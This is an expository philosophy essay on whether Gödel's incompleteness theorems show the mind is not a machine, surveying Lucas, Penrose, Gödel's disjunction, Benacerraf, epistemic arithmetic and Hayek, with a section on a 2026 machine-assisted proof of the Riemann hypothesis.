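If a formal system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true and the system cannot prove it. A person who follows Gödel's proof seems able to see that the sentence is true, and so to know something the system cannot prove. Ernest Nagel and James Newman drew attention to this apparent advantage of people over machines in 1956. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used it to argue that no machine is an adequate model of the mind, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

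Lucas and Penrose both reject mechanism, which in its exact form is the thesis that some Turing machine could produce exactly the mathematical statements that an idealized human mind can prove. The idealized mind has unlimited time, memory and attention, and makes no mistakes. The debate needs this idealization because a living mathematician proves only finitely many theorems, which a machine could store as a list.

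### Lucas's contest

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first. The mechanist names a machine that is supposed to model the mind, and Lucas looks for something a mind can do that the machine cannot. If the machine prints the theorems of PA, Lucas writes down G₀, the Gödel sentence of PA, which the machine will never print. The mechanist may then add G₀ to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine corresponds to a different formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence.

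| Round | System behind the mechanist's machine | Lucas's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PA | G₀ |
| 1 | PA + G₀ | G₁ |
| 2 | PA + G₀ + G₁ | G₂ |
| ω | PA + G₀ + G₁ + G₂ + … | G_ω |
| ω + 1 | the system of round ω, plus G_ω | G_ω₊₁ |

Round ω comes after all the finite rounds. The mechanist reaches it by giving the machine a rule for adding Gödel sentences, so that it has G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on from the start. The machine still corresponds to a formal system, so Lucas replies with that system's Gödel sentence.

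For each sentence that Lucas produces, some later machine can prove it. Lucas accepts this and compares it to the fact that every number has a greater one, but no number is greater than all the others. Similarly, he argues, each piece of mental behaviour might be reproduced by some machine, although no single machine reproduces all of it. Mechanism requires a single machine that matches the mind, so the mechanist has to choose one and keep to that choice.

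In Lucas's terms, the argument is as follows.

1. A machine has a definite, finite set of operations and initial assumptions, so the statements that it can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
2. Any consistent formal system that contains simple arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which is true and which the system cannot prove.
3. A machine that is a model of the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
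4. A mind, standing outside the system, can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
5. So for every machine that anyone proposes as a model of the mind, there is a truth that the mind can produce and the machine cannot.
6. No machine is therefore an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas argues that a machine could not avoid the first premise by making random choices, because a machine doing mathematics can choose at random only among steps its rules allow. For example, it can pick which theorem to prove next, but it cannot add a number to only one side of an equation.

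Lucas also offers an explanation of why minds can outdo machines. A machine's Gödel sentence is in effect a question about the machine's own processes. Lucas holds that a machine can take account of its own performance only with an added part, which makes it a different machine, while a conscious being can reflect on itself and stay the same. This explanation is weak, because PA can already describe its own proofs in detail without an added part. But PA cannot prove that it is consistent, so the fourth premise needs a reason to think that minds do better at that.

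Lucas's 1961 conclusion is narrower than people sometimes think. He wrote that machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and he allowed that a very complicated device might one day answer Gödel questions correctly. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and no longer call it a machine, because its behaviour would no longer follow from the operations of its parts.

### Penrose's version

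In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose asks what procedure mathematicians use to decide what is true. An algorithm is a procedure that a Turing machine can carry out. His argument has these steps.

1. Suppose that mathematicians decide which mathematical statements are true by following an algorithm. They can convince one another by argument, so they must all be following equivalent algorithms.
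2. If they knew what this algorithm was, and knew that it was sound, they would know that its Gödel sentence was true.
3. A sound algorithm cannot establish its own Gödel sentence. They would then know a mathematical truth that their algorithm could not establish, which contradicts the first step.
4. So mathematicians are not using an algorithm that they can know to be sound.
5. Nor are they relying on obscure rules that they could never understand. They accept a proof because they can see, at least in principle, that each step comes down to something simple and obvious.
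6. So mathematicians do not use an algorithm to judge mathematical truth.

If the brain is a physical object that does something no algorithm can do, some physical process must be non-computable. Penrose therefore looked for one in quantum physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he thought that explaining consciousness might take a revolution in physics. In 1994 he published a second argument, which uses the notion of truth differently.

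The reasoning up to step 4 is correct if "know" is strict enough to exclude error. A person who can prove that a system is sound can also prove that it is consistent, which the system itself cannot prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, points out that Gödel reached the same conclusion in a 1951 lecture without claiming to have refuted mechanism. Penrose needs step 5 to get from step 4 to step 6.

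### Do we know that the machine is consistent?

Gödel's theorem is conditional. A system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent and false if it is inconsistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam based an objection on this, first in conversation with Lucas and then in a 1960 paper. Let M be a machine and G its Gödel sentence. We can prove "if M is consistent, then G", but so can M, since this statement is line 7 in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem. To assert G itself, we must know that M is consistent. M's failure to prove its own consistency therefore distinguishes it from us only if we can prove that M is consistent.

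In a retrospect that he read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explains the alleged mistake as a confusion between two claims:

- I can see that if M is consistent, then G is true.
- If M is consistent, then I can see that G is true.

The first is correct, but Lucas needs the second.

Most mathematicians would say they know PA is consistent, because of the proofs from set theory and from Gentzen's principle. They can therefore assert the Gödel sentence of PA, so a machine that prints only the theorems of PA does not match them. But a mechanist would never propose that machine as a model of the mind, because a serious candidate would have to include every principle the idealized mind could ever come to accept, including those used in the consistency proofs. We would then need some other reason to think the whole collection was consistent.

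In 1961 Lucas replied that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem rules out a formal proof of a system's consistency inside that system, but not informal arguments for it. People sometimes contradict themselves, but Lucas considered these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", because people withdraw one of the two statements when they notice the conflict. He added that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all.

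We may well have to assume that the methods mathematicians use are consistent, but an assumption we cannot do without can still be false. The informal arguments also address only this claim about people, not Con(M), which is a statement about numbers and depends on the details of M's program. A person could be quite sure that mathematicians' methods are consistent without having any opinion on Con(M), unless that person also knew that M captured those methods.

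In 1990 Lucas shifted the burden to the mechanist, who claims that M is a model of the mind. An inconsistent machine would be a hopeless model, so the mechanist must vouch for M's consistency before anyone takes the claim seriously. Lucas gets this premise, which his argument needs, by asking whether M would prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, M is inconsistent. If it would not, there is at least one sentence that M does not prove, so M is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

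This works against a mechanist who names a machine and guarantees it, but it lets Lucas use information that M does not have. If the guarantee were added to M as a new axiom, M would prove G as well. Lucas would object that M had become a different machine, but a person who learns from the guarantee something that no amount of thought could have revealed has changed in the same way. Mechanism also does not depend on the guarantee, since it is only the claim that a suitable machine exists, and one could exist even if nobody could name it or vouch for it.

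Penrose's step 5 suggests a different kind of answer, that if every step in mathematics comes down to something obvious, perhaps mathematicians can know that their methods are sound as a whole. The history of set theory counts against this. Mathematicians once found it obvious that for every condition there is a set of the things that satisfy it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the condition "is not a member of itself". The set of all sets that satisfy this condition is a member of itself if and only if it is not, so the system was inconsistent even though each step had looked simple. Lucas mentions this case and says that we would root out any such contradiction once it came to light. That is probably true, but it does not mean that we know in advance that there are none.

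### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Koellner has an example that shows how much Lucas needs to know. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It does not look like a statement of arithmetic, but the logician Georg Kreisel showed that it is equivalent to one of a simple kind, which states that every number passes a certain mechanical test. Jeffrey Lagarias found an especially simple test in 2002. For a number n, let σ(n) be the sum of its divisors and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every n satisfies

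σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln H.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so 12 passes. If some number failed, a long enough calculation would show it.

Let R be the arithmetical version of the hypothesis, and let the mechanist name a machine that prints the theorems of PA + R. This system is consistent exactly when R is true:

- If R is false, some number fails the test. PA can carry out the calculation that shows this, so PA proves ¬R, and PA + R is inconsistent.
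- If PA + R is inconsistent, PA proves ¬R. PA is sound, so R is false.

In 2018 nobody knew whether R was true, so nobody knew whether PA + R was consistent. Lucas's method would still have produced a Gödel sentence for PA + R. That sentence is equivalent to Con(PA + R), which implies R by the first of the two arguments above, so anyone entitled to assert it in 2018 would have had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few lines long. Lucas's question to the mechanist, "Would this machine affirm its own Gödel sentence?", was the Riemann hypothesis in another form, so the mechanist could not have answered it either.

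Koellner considers a reply that Lucas and Penrose could make, which is that the debate is about an idealized mind, and such a mind might be able to settle the Riemann hypothesis in principle even though nobody had done so. But the Riemann hypothesis was only one example. For Lucas to win every round, the idealized mind must be able to tell, for every system, whether it is consistent. It could then decide every statement of the form "every number passes this test", since the argument about R works for any of them. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can do this, because "this program never halts" has the same form. So assuming that the idealized mind can do it already assumes that the mind is not a machine.

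### Adding Gödel sentences without end

Some of Lucas's critics thought that a machine could do his part in the contest with the mechanist. The method for constructing a Gödel sentence is mechanical, so a program can apply it to any formal system that someone describes. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1968 that Lucas must *prove* that he can always improve on the mechanist's machine, and that such a proof could serve as the design for a machine that does the same. The philosopher Judson Webb argued that if Lucas's method is definite enough to rely on, a machine can follow it, and that otherwise we have no reason to believe it always works.

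Lucas replies that he does not need a single method that covers every case. Each refutation is definite, and a machine could produce it. The general claim that such a refutation is always available rests on having "got the hang" of the argument. Lucas compares this to becoming confident of a general statement because one can refute each denial of it case by case.

The dispute then moved to the later rows of the table, which continue past round ω + 1 to ω + 2, ω × 2, ω² and beyond. Each ordinary round adds the latest Gödel sentence, and each limit round, such as ω or ω × 2, collects everything before it. To enter a limit round, the mechanist needs a program that lists the earlier systems, which serves as a name for an ordinal. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no machine can produce names for all the ordinals that have them. Douglas Hofstadter concluded in 1979 that minds might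 be unable to name them all either. Lucas answers that this assumes minds have the same limits as machines, which is the point in dispute. He adds that it is the mechanist who must find names for limit rounds, since Lucas only ever has to go one round further.

Turing had studied these sequences in the late 1930s, in work on what he called ordinal logics. He found that for every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", some system at round ω + 1 proves it. R is true and has this form, so some system at round ω + 1 proves the Riemann hypothesis.

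The proof of Turing's theorem shows why this did not help anyone. We write a program that tests each number in turn. As long as every number passes, the program lists the systems of rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let S be the system that combines everything on the list. If a number ever fails, the program adds S + Con(S) to its own list. A program can refer to its own output in this way by the same kind of construction as in the diagonal lemma.

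If some number fails, then S includes S + Con(S), so S proves its own consistency and, by the second incompleteness theorem, is inconsistent. PA can prove this implication, so S + Con(S) proves that no number fails, which is R. Since R is true, the list contains only the systems of rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on, S is the system of round ω, and S + Con(S) is at round ω + 1.

But before we can trust S + Con(S), we have to know that the program lists exactly those systems, and we know this only if we know that R is true. Turing accepted that recognizing a name for an ordinal takes what he called intuition, and he wanted proofs to mark the steps that use it. Lucas counts this as support for his own view. The theorem, though, shows that a machine can go one round further, which is the part Lucas calls easy. The hard part is knowing whether the previous round's system was consistent, and this is the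 knowledge that Putnam's objection was about.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing replied to Gödelian arguments before Lucas wrote. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems limit machines that never assert anything false, and Turing saw no reason to hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Turing (1950), which proposed the imitation game, made the point again. People often give wrong answers themselves, and catching out a machine is a "petty triumph" over that one machine, not over all machines at once.

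Lucas replied to the second point that one machine at a time is enough, since the mechanist has to settle on one. The first point is harder to answer. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows rules, so we can construct a Gödel sentence for it as for any other.

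This reply is too quick. Suppose the machine starts from PA and goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order. It provisionally accepts each sentence, and switches to the negation if it finds that the sentence contradicts PA together with its earlier choices. It may change its verdict on a sentence, but only finitely many times, so each sentence eventually gets a settled verdict, and the settled verdicts are consistent with one another. No machine can list them, because they would then form a consistent, complete formal system containing PA, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out. So the sentences that the machine ever accepts contradict each other, and the ones that it keeps are not the theorems of any formal system. Lucas's argument requires a consistent formal system, and neither collection is one.

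The machine escapes, but by Tarski's theorem its settled verdicts cannot all be true, because a formula of arithmetic can define them. Lucas noticed that such a machine might accept the negation of a Gödel sentence, and he thought this disqualified it as a model of the mind. He would be right if we knew that the idealized mind never settles on a false statement. We don't know this, because the definition of the idealized mind excludes slips but does not exclude a false axiom that nobody ever finds reason to doubt.

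Lucas also considers a machine that contains a hidden contradiction and has a rule for suppressing it, such as rejecting the longer of any two conflicting proofs. He objects that nobody reasons like this, because a person who finds a contradiction gives up one of the assumptions behind it instead of applying a rule of inference only when convenient. This seems right about people, and it is a reason to reject that particular machine as a model of the mind. A machine that revises its assumptions is a better match, and Gödel's theorems do not rule one out.

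### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge had guided the search but had not mastered all the mathematics in the proof when he released it. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and also covered the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

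The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library certified in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct, based on several programs that check a proof line by line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checkers accepted all of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports similar results from separate checks and confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted on 25 November. By 29 November, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) had extended the method to further functions of the same kind.

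The answer to Koellner's example is therefore that PA + R is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas could now say that the sentence is true, but the knowledge he needed came largely from a machine, so his success would be poor evidence of an ability that machines lack. The proof also undercuts a looser view, often associated with Lucas and Penrose, that machines can only carry out routine steps while people supply the ideas. However, the proof does not show that people needed a machine's help. On the day of the announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo with a proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis, and described it as entirely human work.

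Claude and Lean together resemble the machine that Turing had in mind. Claude can propose wrong proofs, and Lean rejects them. Gödel's theorems limit what the pair can prove, because everything Lean accepts is a theorem of one formal system, and if that system is consistent it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But this limit comes from the checker, and implies little about the search for proofs. Claude can also give, in English, the same informal argument for that Gödel sentence as Lucas would. The argument would depend on the same unproved premise, that Lean's system is consistent.

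The proof gives some reason to doubt Penrose's step 5. Mathematicians accepted the result before anyone could follow the argument as a whole. On 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Penrose could answer that every line of the Lean proof is simple and that a person could check any of them in principle. But in practice, people were convinced by an algorithm that they took to be sound. There is even a formal proof that two of the checkers cannot accept a false proof. That proof is relative to set theory, and by the second incompleteness theorem, Lean's system, if consistent, could not supply it without further assumptions.

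None of this decides what is possible in principle. Lucas never denied that machines could prove hard theorems, and the proof of R is not a case of a machine proving its own Gödel sentence. But one solved problem does not establish the general ability that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments require. A mechanist can replace R with any unproved statement of the same form, and we can assert the new system's Gödel sentence only once we know that the statement is true. No machine can decide all such statements, and Lucas and Penrose would have to show that the idealized mind can decide them all.

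## The view that a mind may be a machine that cannot know which one it is

Gödel thought that his theorems alone leave open the possibility that the mind is a machine. In the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture, given at Brown University on 26 December 1951, he argued only that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. If the mind is a machine, however, it cannot prove which one.

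### Gödel's disjunction

Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* restates the argument in terms of three collections of sentences:

- F contains the sentences that some formal system proves. The same letter can stand for the system.
- K contains the sentences that the idealized mind can prove by any means, not only in one fixed system. These sentences are *absolutely provable*.
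- T contains the true sentences.

Mechanism is the claim that K = F for some system F. The argument assumes that F contains enough arithmetic for the incompleteness theorems to apply, and that K contains only truths.

**If F is sound, it does not prove every truth.** A sound system is consistent, so Con(F) is true, but F cannot prove it, by the second incompleteness theorem.

**If the idealized mind can prove that F is sound, something in K lies outside F.** A proof that F is sound also proves that F is consistent, so Con(F) is in K but not in F. So nobody can consistently say of a system, "I see with mathematical certainty that these axioms are correct, and they contain all the mathematics I could ever prove."

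K goes beyond every system that the idealized mind can prove to be sound. For example, second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA), third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of sets of numbers, proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on upwards. But there may still be a system F* that proves exactly the sentences in K, and the idealized mind could not prove that F* is sound. The mind would then be equivalent to a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", in Gödel's words, and people would mistake this inability for a sign that their powers had no limit.

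**Either no formal system proves exactly the sentences in K, or some truth is absolutely undecidable**, meaning that the idealized mind can neither prove nor refute it. Suppose F* = K. Then F* is sound, because K contains only truths. By Gödel's first claim, some true sentence A is not in F*, and therefore not in K. The negation of A is false, so K does not contain it either.

This last claim is Gödel's disjunction. Both halves of it may be true, so it excludes only one of four combinations:

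| | Some truths are absolutely undecidable | No truths are absolutely undecidable |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind | possible | impossible |
| No machine matches the mind | possible | possible |

If the mind is a machine, some of the truths it misses have a simple form. *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* (Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, 2026) examines which kinds of arithmetical truth a machine could list in full without listing a falsehood. A machine can do this for statements of the form "some number passes this test", by trying numbers until one passes. No machine can do it for statements of the form "every number passes this test", because for any machine that lists no falsehoods, the diagonal lemma supplies a true statement of this form that the machine omits. The paper calls a perfect match between a machine's list and the truths of a given kind "recursive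 self-identification", although the machine does not have to identify its own program. The negative result is equivalent to the first incompleteness theorem, as the paper states. So if the mind is a machine, there is a polynomial equation that has no solution in the natural numbers, but no human being could ever prove this.

### What Gödel believed

Gödel believed that no machine matches the mind and that no truths are absolutely undecidable. He also held that mathematics describes objective concepts, which the mind can perceive. According to *Kurt Gödel and the Logic of Concepts* (2024), he denied that absolutely unsolvable problems exist, even though they would have supported his belief that mathematics is objective.

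Gödel thought that each half of the disjunction counted against materialism. If no machine matches the mind, then the mind is more than the brain, because the brain appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. If some truths are absolutely undecidable, then mathematics is not a human creation, because a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". But a programmer can write a program without being able to tell whether it will ever stop. Gödel could answer that the programmer creates only the instructions, and that whether the program stops is an objective fact that nobody created. That answer assumes the objectivity that the argument was supposed to establish.

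Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", but he did not claim to have proved the half he believed. He expected a proof that the mind is not a machine to become possible once logicians resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

*Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, by Aldini, Fano and Graziani, quotes a 1972 remark in which Gödel even allowed that people might discover a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition. They would discover it "empirically", and could not prove that it was equivalent or that its theorems were all correct. The limit therefore applies to mathematical proof and not to evidence in general. Neuroscientists might one day have excellent evidence that a particular program describes human mathematical thinking, and so have good evidence that the corresponding system is consistent.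 But this evidence would not be a proof, so it would not put the consistency sentence in K, and no contradiction would follow.

### Benacerraf's argument

Gödel's lecture remained unpublished until 1995. Meanwhile the philosopher Paul Benacerraf had reached a similar conclusion in 1967, by asking what Lucas's argument against mechanism really proves. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of the 1967 paper, considers everything that a certain person can prove, together with its logical consequences. Call this collection S, and let W be the output of some machine. Benacerraf makes three assumptions:

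- (a) The person can prove that W contains enough arithmetic.
- (b) The person can prove that everything in W is also in S.
- (c) Everything in S is also in W.

Whatever the person can prove is true, so S is consistent. The person can follow this reasoning, and by (b) can therefore prove that W is consistent. By (a), the person can turn this into a proof of the arithmetical sentence Con(W). So Con(W) is in S, and by (c) it is also in W. W therefore proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent. But by (b) W is part of S, and S is consistent, so W must be consistent too.

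Lucas would reject (c) and conclude that the person can prove things the machine cannot. Benacerraf points out that the contradiction shows only that at least one of the three assumptions is false. A mechanist can keep (c) and reject (a) or (b), which both concern what the person can prove about the machine. In Benacerraf's words, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

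A person needs a machine's program to construct its Gödel sentence. Seeing only the sentences a machine produces does not reveal its program, even if the machine is a copy of the person's own mind. Benacerraf adds that a person who is a machine cannot obey Socrates's injunction to "know thyself".

Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that his argument was a way to refute any particular machine a mechanist puts forward, not a direct proof. This does not refute Benacerraf's conclusion, because that conclusion concerns a machine nobody has identified.

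Benacerraf had a more serious worry about his assumption that whatever a person can prove is true. Suppose the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "this person cannot prove D". If the person could prove D, then D would be true, and the person could not prove it. So the person cannot prove D, and D is true. But this reasoning proves D, and the person can follow it, so the person can prove D after all. The contradiction arises without any assumption about machines, so an exact theory of K has to prevent it.

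### Epistemic arithmetic

In the 1980s William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro, building on work by John Myhill, developed a theory that does so, called epistemic arithmetic (EA). It adds a symbol K to the language of PA. For every sentence A, the sentence KA means that the idealized mind can prove A, or, for short, that it knows A. K attaches to a sentence, as ¬ does, while Prov applies to a code number. EA therefore has no formula meaning "the mind knows the sentence with code x", which the diagonal lemma would need to produce Benacerraf's sentence D.

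Four axioms describe K:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KA, for every truth A of pure logic | The mind knows all logical truths. |
| K(A → B) → (KA → KB) | The mind knows whatever follows from what it knows. |
| KA → A | Whatever the mind knows is true. |
| KA → KKA | If the mind knows something, it knows that it knows it. |

In EA, the mind also knows the axioms of PA and these four axioms. In particular, it knows that whatever it knows is true.

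The second and fourth axioms correspond to the derivability conditions D2 and D3. The third corresponds to the reflection principle □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves an instance of this principle only when it also proves A.

This mind is extremely powerful, since most logical truths have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants it these abilities as a concession to Lucas and Penrose. The more K contains, the easier it should be to show that no machine matches it, so a failure to show this even for such a strong K would be a serious problem for their arguments.

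To express Gödel's disjunction, we also need a way to say that some true sentence is not known. The system EAT extends EA with a truth predicate for EA's sentences, along with Tarski's principles for that predicate. Reinhardt proved the disjunction in EAT.

### The order of "knows" and "there is"

A woman whose parents abandoned her as a baby and left no record of her birth knows that she was born on some date, but she doesn't know which date. "She knows that there is a date" is true of her and "there is a date that she knows" is false, although the two use the same words in a different order.

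Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism in the same way. Let Fₑ be the output of the machine with program number e. Then "K = Fₑ" means this machine prints exactly the arithmetical sentences the mind knows.

| Version of mechanism | In symbols | The woman's birth | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a machine that matches the mind. | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | There is a date on which she was born. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
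| The mind knows that there is a machine that matches it. | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | She knows that there is a date on which she was born. | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to match it. | ∃e K(K = Fₑ) | There is a date that she knows to be the date of her birth. | No (Reinhardt) |

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof that the last version is inconsistent. Suppose the mind knows that it matches machine e. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "machine e does not print D".

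1. The mind knows that machine e prints exactly what the mind knows. So it knows that D is equivalent to ¬KD.
2. The mind also knows KD → D. If D were false, KD would be true by step 1, and then D would be true. So D is true.
3. The mind can carry out this reasoning, because it knows each of the premises. So it knows D.
4. Machine e therefore prints D, which makes D false. But the mind knows only truths.

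Alexander also shows how a machine can satisfy axioms like these, in a slightly simpler setting. The machine prints all the logical consequences of the axioms of PA and the axioms for K, and KA means "A is on the machine's list". Under this reading, all the axioms are true, so they are consistent with the claim that a machine matches the mind.

A machine can know that all its knowledge is true only if it does not know its own program. The machine's list includes KA → A for every sentence A. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theorem is about the formula □A, which describes the machine's output, and the list does not state that K and □ have the same meaning. If the machine also knew its own program, it could replace KA with □A and prove □A → A for every A. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every sentence, including the false ones.

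This machine may be a poor model of a mathematician because it knows too little arithmetic. As Aldini and colleagues note, the axioms for K add no new theorems about numbers, so the machine knows only the arithmetic that PA proves. It does not know that PA is consistent, for example, though mathematicians can prove this in set theory. But the same construction works if we give the machine more axioms about numbers, as long as they are true and a machine can list them.

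It was harder to prove that the mind can also know that it matches some machine. Reinhardt conjectured that this was consistent with the axioms, and Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000 using results about ordinals.

Therefore, no argument from the axioms of EAT alone can refute mechanism. Koellner thinks that these axioms cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assume about the mind, and suggests that both men confused "there is no machine that we can know ourselves to be" with "there is no machine that we are". The results do not show that mechanism is true, and a new principle about K might still rule it out. Penrose tries to supply one in his second argument, which uses a notion of truth that applies to itself.

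### Knowing one's program or knowing that one is right

Reinhardt's contradiction has two sources: the mind knows its own program, and it knows that its knowledge is true. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gave up the second and built a machine that has the first. In this setting "the machine knows A" means only that A is on the list of sentences it prints. The construction is as follows:

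1. For each number n, take the axioms of PA, the axioms for K without KA → A, and a further axiom stating that the machine knows exactly what program n prints. Add that the machine knows all of these.
2. A program can list the consequences of the axioms for any given n. For most numbers n, this is not the list that program n prints, so the further axiom is wrong about the machine.
3. Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to use its own code, guarantees that there is a number n for which program n prints exactly the consequences of the axioms for n.

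For that n, the further axiom is true, and Alexander proves that everything else on the list is true. So the machine knows its own program and knows only truths, but does not know that it knows only truths.

Gödel had already told the logician Hao Wang that if a computer matched mathematical intuition, either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it works correctly.

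People who follow the construction can prove that everything the machine knows is true, which the machine cannot do. Another machine can have this advantage too, so it does not set minds apart, although it may look like the one Lucas claimed for them. Alexander describes families of machines in which each machine knows every machine's program, including its own, and knows that the machines earlier in a certain order know only truths. The order must not go backwards forever. No machine in such a family knows that it, too, knows only truths.

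Aldini and colleagues found a narrow exception. Their machine knows its own program and knows one instance of "if I know A, then A is true" (KA → A), where A is a statement about what the program returns when it runs on its own code. They regard this as evidence that self-reference increases what a machine can know. The gain is small, however, because by Löb's theorem a machine like Alexander's can know KA → A only when it already knows A.

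### Is K a definite collection?

Many logicians who reject the arguments of Lucas and Penrose accept Gödel's disjunction. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, rejects both. By Tarski's theorem, no formal system proves exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, T, so every collection of sentences differs either from T or from the output of every formal system. Avron accepts this as a trivial mathematical fact. But deriving Gödel's disjunction from it means applying it to K, which is legitimate only if K is a definite collection. The same argument could be made about "all statements that follow from justified axioms", and the result would be no clearer than the word "justified".

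Avron doubts that K is definite because mathematicians disagree about what counts as a proof. For most of history, nearly all of them rejected proofs that treated an infinite collection as a finished whole, while Gödel used such collections freely. Anyone who speaks of "the human mind" assumes that an idealized Euclid and an idealized Gödel would eventually accept the same proofs. That may be true, but it is not a theorem of logic. If it is false, there are many collections K, and a sentence that is absolutely undecidable for one person may be provable for another.

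Reinhardt's proof of the disjunction in EAT does not answer this objection. EAT uses ordinary logic, in which KA is either true or false for every sentence A, so it assumes that K is definite. The proof therefore establishes the disjunction only for those who accept that assumption. Koellner accepts it for the sake of argument, but he too has doubts about the idealized mind.

The disjunction holds even if K contains falsehoods, as long as K is consistent. Suppose the idealized mind accepts a false axiom but remains consistent, and some formal system proves exactly what the mind can prove. By Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem, there is still a sentence that the mind can neither prove nor refute, and either that sentence or its negation is true. If the mind were inconsistent, it could prove everything, and the disjunction would fail.

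Avron also objects to the step from K to the brain. For this step, Gödel has to assume that a Turing machine can reproduce whatever a physical machine such as the brain produces, by whatever means. This assumption is stronger than the Church–Turing thesis, and the evidence for that thesis does not support this stronger claim.

An ordinary computer that revises its beliefs by trial and error can settle on a set of beliefs that no formal system produces exactly. So if K consisted of the beliefs that mathematicians eventually settle on, K could differ from the output of every formal system even if mathematicians were such computers. One might reply that the computer's settled beliefs are not proofs and do not belong in K, because it cannot always tell whether a belief is settled. But mathematicians have also withdrawn axioms that once seemed certain, as they did after Russell's paradox.

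*Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024) considers this possibility for an idealized mathematician whose beliefs stabilize over time. It defends the assumption that they stabilize on truths by arguing that mathematical knowledge appears to do so. Under that assumption, a version of Gödel's disjunction holds for such a mathematician too. If a machine produces the mathematician's beliefs by trial and error, arithmetic can define the set of beliefs that eventually settle but not the set of all arithmetical truths, so the mathematician never settles on some of those truths.

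## The view that no mind can fully understand itself

Gödel and Benacerraf argued only that a mind equivalent to a machine could not prove which machine it is. Other writers have defended a wider limit that would apply to anything that tries to explain, predict or observe itself. Some took ideas from Gödel, but their arguments are mostly about physical systems.

### Hayek's argument from complexity

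In his 1952 psychology book *The Sensory Order*, the economist Friedrich Hayek describes the brain as an apparatus for classifying nerve impulses. To explain something, in his view, is to build a model of it out of these classes. He argues that any such apparatus must be more complex than the things it classifies. If so, no brain can fully explain itself or another equally complex brain.

If objects can differ in n yes-or-no properties, an apparatus that responds to all these differences needs a separate response for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. Three properties, such as being round, red and heavy, give eight combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Hayek measures the complexity of an object by the number of classes it belongs to, and the complexity of the apparatus by the number of classes it can tell apart, which is far larger. His simplest example is a machine that sorts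 objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths even though each object has only one.

He also considers a calculator whose highest possible result is 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999, another 499,999,999 pairs that add up to 999,999,998, and so on. The total is larger than 999,999,999, so the calculator cannot display the number of calculations it can perform.

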